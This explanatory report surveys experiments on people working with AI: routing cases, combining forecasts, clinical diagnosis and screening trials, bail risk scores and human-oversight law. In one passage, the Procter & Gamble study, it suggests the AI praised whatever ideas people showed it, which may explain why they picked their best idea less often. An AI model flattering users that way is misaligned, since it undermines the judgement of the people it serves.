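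Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than existing methods on four sets of images. But at any given level of tiredness, their simulated people are equally likely to be wrong on every image. A real expert has particular strengths, like the radiologist with her notes, and these are the main reason to send cases to her.

The harm from sending reviewers one more case can also depend on the current state of the system, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which considers reviewers with limited capacity. On a busy day, each case a content moderator takes delays another, even though an hour of her time costs the company the same as on a quiet day.

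### Combining two separate answers

Routing throws away one partner's opinion on every case. If both partners can afford to answer everything, a formula can use both.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (2022). People and several image-recognition programs labelled the same photographs, which the researchers had made hard to recognise by adding noise, and the people also rated their confidence. A statistical model then learned how reliable each partner's confidence was and which labels each tended to confuse, and combined their answers accordingly. Peng and colleagues showed that a fixed rule can fail badly without data on how the partners behave.

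A person and a program combined did better than two people or two programs, even when one partner was less accurate, as long as the gap in accuracy was not too large. How large the gap could be depended on how strongly the partners' confidence was correlated. Including people's confidence ratings improved the results.

A simple calculation shows why different errors can matter more than equal skill. Suppose a manager forecasts monthly sales with a typical error of 10 units, and she averages her forecast with a program's. If neither forecast is systematically too high or too low, the typical error of the average is

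$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_A^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A}$$

where $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_A$ are her typical error and the program's, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors.

If a program is as accurate as she is but its errors have a correlation of 0.9 with hers, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error only from 10 to 9.7. A much less accurate program, with a typical error of 15 but no correlation, reduces it to 9.0, or to 8.3 if her forecast gets 69% of the weight instead of half. With uncorrelated errors, an equal-weight average helps her as long as the program's typical error is below 17.3. At a correlation of 0.9, the program's error has to be below 10.5.

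A person who either accepts or rejects advice always ends up with one of two existing answers, and so does a routing rule. Ferrario proves that neither can do better than someone who knows whom to believe on every case, who would score 88 in the radiologist's example. Averaging two numbers can do better, because the average can be closer to the truth than either number. If the manager forecasts 110 sales, the program forecasts 90 and the shop sells 100, the average is exactly right.

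This doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no questions. If the manager thinks an event is 60% likely and the program's estimate is 80%, the average of 70% is further from the truth than one of those estimates, whether or not the event happens. Averaging may still beat each partner over many questions. To beat both on a single question, the formula has to give a probability higher or lower than both estimates, as when two independent 80% judgements combine to give 94%.

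### When people choose what to hand over

In many workplaces, the person decides which tasks to give to the AI. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared this with letting the AI decide which tasks to give to the person. Participants classified images with the help of a program that was more accurate than they were. When the program handed over the images it classified with the least certainty, the pair did better than the program alone, even if the person wasn't very good at the task. People gained nothing from delegating when they chose which images to hand over.

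People sensibly handed over the images they thought they would get wrong, but they misjudged which images those were. Aversion to algorithms did not explain the result, as people seemed to appreciate the help. The radiologist would misjudge her scans in the same way if she didn't realise that she gets only half the dense ones right. She would keep those along with the surgery scans, and the pair would score 79 instead of a possible 85.

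The program in that experiment relied only on its own confidence, which is the simple rule that fails on the radiologist's scans. The rule presumably worked because people were still fairly good at the images that confused the program. This is common with photographs of everyday things, but an employer would need to check whether it holds for other work.

Later experiments have tested ways to improve delegation. Pinski, Adam and Benlian, in *AI Knowledge* (2023), taught some of their 111 participants how AI works and about human performance and biases. Those participants' delegation more closely matched whether they thought they or the AI suited the task, and closer matching was associated with better performance. The lesson also made them less keen to use AI in future. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), had an AI choose which cases to delegate to 196 participants.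 People performed better and were more satisfied with the work, whether or not they knew that an AI had chosen their cases.

### Three partners in a stock-ordering game

The stock-ordering study by Baek and colleagues divides one job among a mathematical formula, a language model and a person. The formula estimates demand from past sales and calculates an order. The language model can also read the date and a description of the product. The score is profit as a share of the most a shop could earn by meeting all demand with no stock left over.

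The researchers first tested the formula and the model (Gemini 3 Flash) in different roles, without people, on 1,320 simulated problems. In a third of these, deliveries took an unpredictable time and some never arrived.

| Arrangement | All problems | Unreliable deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.353 |
| Model forecasts, formula orders | 0.501 | 0.218 |
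| Formula recommends, model orders | 0.538 | 0.385 |

Both ways of combining the model and the formula beat either alone, but the best division depended on how reliable deliveries were. When deliveries took a fixed time, it worked best to have the model forecast demand and the formula calculate the order. When deliveries were unreliable, the model had to make the final decision on the order, because the formula kept counting lost shipments as stock on its way. A fixed list of each one's strengths would have led to the same division in both cases.

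In the experiment with people, 69 participants each managed up to three products based on real clothing sales, with a different arrangement for each product. Participants scored highest, at 0.534, when they placed the order themselves after seeing both recommendations. The best alternative scored 0.484, an average that uses the better of two arrangements for each product (a person with only the formula, or the model with the formula). The gain is about 10% and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

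The advantage varied by product. Baek and colleagues compared people who had the model's help with whichever did better, the model alone or each person without it. The average gain was clear for one product (0.048) but could have been zero for the other two (−0.012 and 0.022). The people working without the model also had the formula, so the experiment doesn't show how unaided people would have done.

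People seem to have helped by doing the same kind of thinking as the model. They raised orders to make up for missing shipments that the model hadn't accounted for, ordered fewer blazers in summer, and reacted to sudden changes in demand. The researchers describe the two as similar reasoners who make partly different mistakes. This fits the sales calculation above better than it fits the Fitts list, which assumes that partners are useful because they have different abilities.

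The benefit may also depend on the model. Gemini 3 Flash is a fast, cheap model, and a better one might notice the missing shipments by itself. Baek and colleagues say that stronger models could reduce or reverse the disadvantage of letting the AI place the orders while people only give guidance.

### One person with AI, or two people without it

Dividing work between people and AI also means deciding how many people to include. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, reports an experiment on this with 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, run between May and July 2024. They spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and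 development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges who didn't know who had used AI rated the proposals.

| | Average quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, using half the staff time. Adding a second person made almost no difference to average quality when the first already had AI. Giving a pair AI raised average quality by about 0.15, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

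AI also seemed to replace some of a human partner's expertise. Researchers working alone without AI proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. Employees who rarely worked on new products gained almost nothing from a human partner (0.02) but a good deal from AI (0.32).

A company that cares mainly about its best ideas may still find a second person worthwhile. About 15% of the pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth, compared with 5.8% of people working alone without AI. The evidence that pairs with AI did so more often than individuals with AI is weaker (p = 0.06), and the difference from pairs without AI could easily be chance (p = 0.19).

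All these gains are augmentation. The experiment had no condition in which the AI wrote proposals by itself, so it can't show synergy. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposal, so quite possibly GPT-4 alone would have scored nearly as well. The participants also worked together online for just one day, and most didn't know each other.

In the experiment, everyone wrote down five ideas and then picked one to develop. AI improved the ideas, but people who used it were worse at picking the best one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and 20% for picking at random. One possible reason is that the AI praised whatever people showed it. A company might therefore use AI to produce ideas and ask two people without it to choose among them, though the experiment did not include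 this arrangement.

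## What happens when doctors decide with AI?

Doctors are among the few professionals whom researchers have tested with AI on tasks close to their everyday work, and the results conflict. In one large experiment, seeing an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' readings of chest X-rays, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. In a Swedish trial, breast screening with AI found more cancers and required far less reading by radiologists. Doctors who consulted language models performed much better in some trials and barely better in others.

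### Accurate advice on chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. Each read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) and some with both.

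The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each possible finding. It had no access to the clinical history, which can change what a shadow on the lung means. The shadow is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but without a cough it could be blood, and cancer becomes more likely.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that average.

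By that measure, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. A formula that combined their unaided judgements with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

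Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it confidently predicted that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the judgements of those who, without the AI, had been confident that nothing was there.

### Two mistakes in using the AI

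Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of evidence, where 1 is the correct weight. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26, which is close to the 0.285 that Kong and colleagues estimated for online workers on ChatBench. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

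Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a decision worse, because the radiologist still moves her estimate in the right direction, just not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can do harm because it can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI then reports 30%. Because 30% is higher than 10%, it looks like evidence for the finding, and with the weights above she would raise her estimate to about 59%. But if the AI usually gives around 60% to X-rays with shadows like this one, its 30% is unexpectedly low and she should lower her estimate.

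The researchers tested this explanation by sorting the radiologists' assessments according to where the AI's prediction would lead someone who ignored the overlap. Error here is the difference, in percentage points, between the radiologist's stated probability and the correct answer of 0% or 100%.

| Effect of treating the AI's prediction as independent | Share of assessments | Change in error after seeing the AI |
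|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 |

Weighted by share of assessments, the changes average about +0.2 points, which is practically nothing. ChatBench couldn't show whether sharing evidence makes good advice harmful, because its people and AI shared too little. The radiologists shared an image with their AI, and in most of these assessments its advice led them further from the specialists' answer.

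### Who should read which X-ray?

The researchers then worked out the best way to assign X-rays once the AI had made its prediction. They put the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and tried a range of costs for a missed finding. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mainly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

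The assignment with the fewest costly errors would also save about half the cost of the radiologist's time, compared with having her read everything. But the calculation covers one finding at a time. A radiologist may need to see the AI's prediction for one finding but not for another, and a hospital can't easily show her only one of them. The researchers also note that radiologists might behave differently if they knew the system sent them only certain cases.

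The case for having radiologists and the AI work separately also depends on the radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. About 48% of the radiologists improved on average with the AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Martin (2026) reanalysed the experiment in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* and found larger gains among radiologists who had a more realistic view of their own accuracy. Training radiologists to judge their own accuracy might therefore help, though nobody in this experiment received such training.

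### Breast screening with one reader or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that changed this for half of about 106,000 women. An AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans.

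An earlier analysis of the trial found that this reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If about one scan in ten gets a second reader, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, so dropping the second reader for the other 90 can account for nearly all of the saving.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. A cancer counted as missed if it was found between one screening and the next (an *interval cancer*). In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly got the all-clear, so the AI group did not find more cancers simply by recalling more women. The gain was larger among women with extremely dense breasts, whose scans are harder to read. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that screening with AI detected 71.1% of cancers in these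 women, compared with 60% without AI.

Interval cancers matter more to patients than the detection rate, because they are the tumours that screening failed to catch in time. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). This 12% reduction could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI would not make interval cancers meaningfully more common.

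The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with about 262 and 93 without it. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The 80.5% figure includes all of them as successes, so it may overstate how much women benefit. But ICT&health reports that fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were aggressive or advanced, which suggests that some of the extra detections were important.

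The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two without it for most scans, much as one Procter & Gamble employee with AI did at least as well as two without. It can't show synergy, because no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone. It also can't separate the effect of choosing how many radiologists read a scan from the effect of showing them the AI's marks. The marks, or knowing that a scan had a high score, may account for much of the extra detection, since two radiologists would have read the high-scoring scans even without AI.

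### Doctors with a language model

Image-reading programs give a score or mark an area, but a language model can discuss the whole case, so doctors might find it easier to use well. Goh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 50 US doctors. The doctors worked through written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored their lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed.

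Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, although the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had given GPT-4 each complete case with a carefully written prompt. The doctors had no training in using it, and some may have treated it like a search engine, asking narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case.

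Later trials found larger gains. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases in which they had to decide what to do next for a patient, such as which treatment to start, rather than make a diagnosis. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a custom version of GPT. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

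| Trial | Doctors with AI, compared with doctors without it | AI alone, compared with doctors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | +2 points | +16 points |
| Goh and colleagues, what to do next | +6.5 points | about +7 points |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion first | +10 points | +15 points |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion second | +7 points | +15 points |

The last three rows show clear augmentation. None of the rows shows synergy, although in the last three the difference between doctors with AI and the AI alone could be due to chance. The order of the opinions made no significant difference. Everett and colleagues may have found a larger gain than the first trial because the summary of disagreements kept clinicians from overlooking the AI's opinion. But the two trials also used different cases and AI systems, and no trial has compared the summary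 with ordinary chat while keeping everything else the same.

Doctors can do better on average with AI by following its advice without checking it, provided the advice is usually good. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output. Half saw correct advice on all six cases, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors on three of the six. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. The training did not stop bad advice from lowering scores, and because the study had no untrained group, we can't tell whether training reduced the effect.

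### When the AI is far ahead

More recent AI systems outperform doctors by a much larger margin on test cases. OpenAI's reasoning model diagnosed 67% of emergency cases correctly or nearly correctly, compared with 55% for doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The cases included patients whom the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had already treated.

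In October 2026 Microsoft reported a bigger gap in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents that discuss a case like a panel of doctors. The 304 hardest cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the first version of the study, explains that a separate language model holds the case file and reveals a fact only when asked for it. The doctor or the AI system has to choose which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis.

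MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Doctors found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. The doctors were generalists working alone, but a hospital would normally send the harder cases to specialists or a team, so 36% is a poor estimate of how often hospitals solve them. The comparison is fairer for the emergency cases, which generalists see every day.

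The reported results compare MAI-DxO with doctors, but no group of doctors used the system, so the results don't show what would happen if a doctor had it as an adviser. In Microsoft's next study, patients at Beth Israel will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently, so that study won't test it as an adviser either.

A doctor could add only a little to such a system on these cases. If the doctors did equally well on the cases the AI solved and the cases it missed, a doctor would be right and the AI wrong in about 6 of every 100 cases. The true number is probably lower, because the cases the AI missed are likely to be harder for doctors too. A doctor who often overruled the AI would introduce more errors than she corrected, unless she could recognise those few cases. She might add more with real patients, because she could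 examine them and notice things missing from the file.

### Patients who consult a chatbot

Members of the public also ask language models about symptoms, usually without a doctor present. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well this works in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

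When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action at most 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a condition.

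The conversations show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms the model needed. Two people with nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage described them slightly differently, and the model told one to rest in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. The second loss, which was about as large, occurred because people often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when the model had mentioned it, perhaps because it had suggested several and they couldn't tell which was right.

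The participants therefore couldn't have reached 94.9% by trusting the model more, because it had less information in the conversations than in the direct test. If doctors in the trials also typed in only part of a case, the gap between "AI alone" and "doctor with AI" partly reflects how much of the case reached the AI. A model that asked more questions could close some of this gap. The Oxford team also tested AI-simulated patients, which did better than the real participants, so a company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients may miss the problem.

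### Why the results differ

One reason is how information was divided between the person and the AI. In the trials with written cases, the doctor and the model could in principle read the same text, so the doctor had no extra information and could probably do no better than match the model. The radiologists had the clinical history, which the AI lacked, but couldn't combine it properly with the AI's prediction. The Oxford participants had all the information, but the model had only what they typed. Each problem needs a different solution. If the radiologists' AI also read the clinical history, for example, it would have more information, but the radiologists would have less to add.

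How a hospital fits the AI into the work also matters. In the Swedish trial, the AI saved most of the reading time by deciding how many radiologists would look at each scan, which required no one to weigh its opinion. The chest X-ray experiment changed only what radiologists saw on their screens. The two studies aren't a clean comparison, since they used different AI systems and the Swedish control group had two readers per scan. A screening programme could learn more by using the same AI score to assign readers to every scan, but showing the AI's marks to only a random half of its radiologists.

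Doctors may also behave differently with real patients and after years with the same system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it reported a clot and 97% when it didn't. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, but by the second year only 12%. Some radiologists still rejected half of them, and others accepted nearly all.

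Over the whole period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, with no loss of speed and no change in patients' death rate. The stable death rate is reassuring about serious harm, but it is too crude a measure to reveal a small change in missed clots. The fall in rejections is also hard to interpret. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, which short experiments leave no time for. Or they may have checked less carefully, just as some endoscopists seem to have lost skill after getting used to AI. Independent experts could find out which by rereading a sample of the scans on which the AI reported clots in each year, without knowing what the AI or the first radiologist had decided.

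## Does requiring human approval prevent bad automated decisions?

Many laws and organisations require a person to review automated decisions. Review prevents bad decisions only if reviewers notice and change them, and the evidence that they do is mixed. A judge in Wisconsin avoided unnecessary bail orders that a risk formula would have made, but decided no better with the formula than without it. Child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many scores that a computer fault had distorted, but still acted on more than half of the false alarms.

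### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act sets extra rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring, education, migration and essential services. *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

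Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

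Most of these duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

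Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the trial in Pakistan, wrong advice lowered doctors' scores even though they had been trained to check AI output.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people have not shown they can provide the oversight these policies require. He thinks the policies also do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the reviewer when it goes wrong.

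Suppose an agency buys a program to flag benefit fraud, and gives a caseworker three minutes to approve each accusation. When the program wrongly accuses a family, the agency can blame the caseworker who approved it, although she had no time to investigate and no say in buying the program. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review (Hindi, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, 2025).

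Even a reviewer who catches most errors can make things worse overall. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 30 of the errors but also reverses 5% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds about 48 new errors. The total rises from 50 to about 68. If $e$ is the share of decisions the program gets wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and $w$ the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses, review reduces the number of errors only if

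$$c\,e > w\,(1-e)$$

When the program is more accurate, a reviewer is less likely to catch more errors than she adds. If it got only 10 decisions wrong, the same reviewer would catch 6 of those errors and add about 50. Review could still be worthwhile if the errors she caught were much more serious than those she added, such as wrongful imprisonment compared with a short delay.

Green proposes making institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have input before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

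### Three reasons to keep a person anyway

One reply to Green is that people may want a human decision-maker even if she is no more accurate. Imai (2025), in a talk titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, suggests that we may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable. But holding a reviewer accountable is fair only if she had the time, information and authority to decide differently. Otherwise it is better to hold the official who chose the system accountable, and doing so doesn't require anyone to approve individual cases.

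People also need a way to appeal. Suppose a program wrongly refuses a benefit to 20 of 1,000 applicants and correctly refuses it to 200. If 15 of the first group and 45 of the second appeal, a quarter of the reviewer's cases are wrongful refusals. If she had to approve all 1,000 decisions, only 2% would be. With 60 cases instead of 1,000, she can spend far longer on each, and the applicants can give her facts that the program never had. But appeals won't help people who don't know they can challenge a decision, and people who receive a benefit by mistake won't appeal.

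Finally, a reviewer may know something that the data leave out. A caller to a child-abuse hotline might mention that a violent relative moved back in yesterday, which no database would show yet. This argument does depend on reviewers making better decisions, so researchers can test it.

### A judge with a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether to release the person until trial and on what conditions. Many courts give judges the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second, local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. These formulas are much simpler than most modern AI, but the judge faces the same question of when to overrule the recommendation.

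In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues report what they call the first randomised trial of such a score with real judges' decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the score only if the last digit of the case number was even. The analysis covers 1,891 people's first arrests during the study. The judge either released each person on a signed promise to return or required them to pay cash bail before going free.

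The judge required bail in 25.2% of cases without the formula's score and 25.6% with it, but agreed with the formula's recommendations slightly more often after seeing them. According to figures from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), when the formula recommended bail, the judge imposed it 43% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 52% of the time after seeing it. When the formula recommended release, the judge imposed bail 15% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 11% of the time after seeing it.

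### Outcomes that nobody can see

It is hard to tell whether those changes were improvements. Bail is unnecessary if the person would have stayed out of trouble without it, but once the judge requires it, nobody can find out. Even people who pay and go free might behave differently because they have money at stake. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. It arises whenever a decision determines which outcomes people see. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan.

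Randomisation makes it possible to compare the judge's decisions with and without the score, even though nobody can count all the mistakes in either group. The first analysis of the trial gives these figures for new crimes:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, then committed a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Released without bail, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
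| Cash bail, so the outcome without bail is unknown | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Case numbers decided which cases came with the score, so the share of people who would stay out of trouble without bail should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. With the score, the judge correctly released 0.7 percentage points more of these people, and so must have imposed unnecessary bail on 0.7 points fewer. The judge also released 1.1 points fewer people who went on to commit a crime. The total is about 1.7 points fewer mistakes, but the margin of error on these raw counts is roughly 7 points either way.

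In their later analysis, published in *PNAS* in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between cases. They again found no significant improvement, and no sign that the score made the judge better at knowing when to overrule the formula.

### Was the judge better than the formula?

No group in the trial had the formula decide alone, but the records still allow a comparison with the judge. In the cases where the judge did not see the score, the judge and the formula would have made the same mistakes whenever they agreed. When they disagreed, the judge released 195 people for whom the formula recommended bail, and their outcomes are on record. The difference between the judge's results and the formula's is unknown only for the 89 people on whom the judge imposed bail but whom the formula would have released. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore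 calculated the best and worst results the formula could have had.

Even in the best case, the formula would have imposed bail unnecessarily on more people than the judge did. There was no clear difference in how many people each would have released who then committed a crime. Human approval therefore prevented bad automated decisions here, if the alternative was to follow the formula every time. But the judge did about as well without the formula, so the county could have avoided the same mistakes by not using it.

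This conclusion depends partly on how one weighs the two kinds of error. The judge alone was clearly preferable to the formula if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. At lower ratios, the data don't show which was better. The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and found it harsher than the judge too. But it had only the formula's inputs, so the result reveals little about how a current model would do with the whole case file. The analysis covers only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

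In a newer trial of the same score, judges were harsher than the formula. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah, where judges made the first decision from a paper file, without a hearing or a defence lawyer. The judges released about 18% of people without bail when they didn't have the score and 24% when they did. The more harmful one considers bail itself, the more often the analysis supports giving judges the score. Someone who cares mostly about preventing crime might reach a different conclusion from the same data.

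Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also found large gaps in the evidence on how individual judges respond to the scores.

### Staff who overrode a faulty score

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors comes from an accident at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Hotline staff are given a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the children are to be reported again or removed from home. Staff then decide whether to send an investigator. If the score for removal is 18 or more, they need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

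After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a fault gave it some wrong data, often zeros in place of real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff saw. Staff took some account of the tool. Among calls whose correct score would have triggered the supervisor rule, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards.

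When the tool wrongly triggered the rule, staff overrode it on 43% of calls and investigated the other 57%. They overrode 34% of all such alarms, right or wrong, so much of their apparent error-catching may have been a general willingness to overrule the tool.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, social workers offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second. This suggests staff had recognised real problems, although nobody knows what investigators would have found in the calls staff turned away.

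Most of the errors in the scores were small, and even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a particular child. The staff also had unusual advantages in catching mistakes. They heard from the caller, could look up the correct information in the county's records, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. A reviewer who sees only the machine's output and has three minutes to approve it has none of these advantages, so the study supports human review only where the reviewer can examine the case independently.

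### Oversight that loosens in stages

Oversight can also start strict and loosen as evidence builds, as in a Utah pilot where an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system can prescribe on its own. After that, a random sample of about 10% of prescriptions gets a safety review.

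Suppose a state let an AI system issue new acne prescriptions under a similar three-stage plan. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the system's decisions on the next 400 after they are made, and then check a weekly sample.

Only the first stage can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. How much the first two stages can reveal depends mainly on how common bad prescriptions are:

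| Share of prescriptions that are bad | Chance of at least one among the first 100 patients | Chance of at least one among the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

These figures assume one prescription per patient and a physician who recognises every bad one. If she recognises only half, her chance of finding a problem that affects 1 in 100 prescriptions among the first 100 patients falls from 63% to 39%. Finding no bad prescriptions among 100 patients is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, and finding none among 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%.

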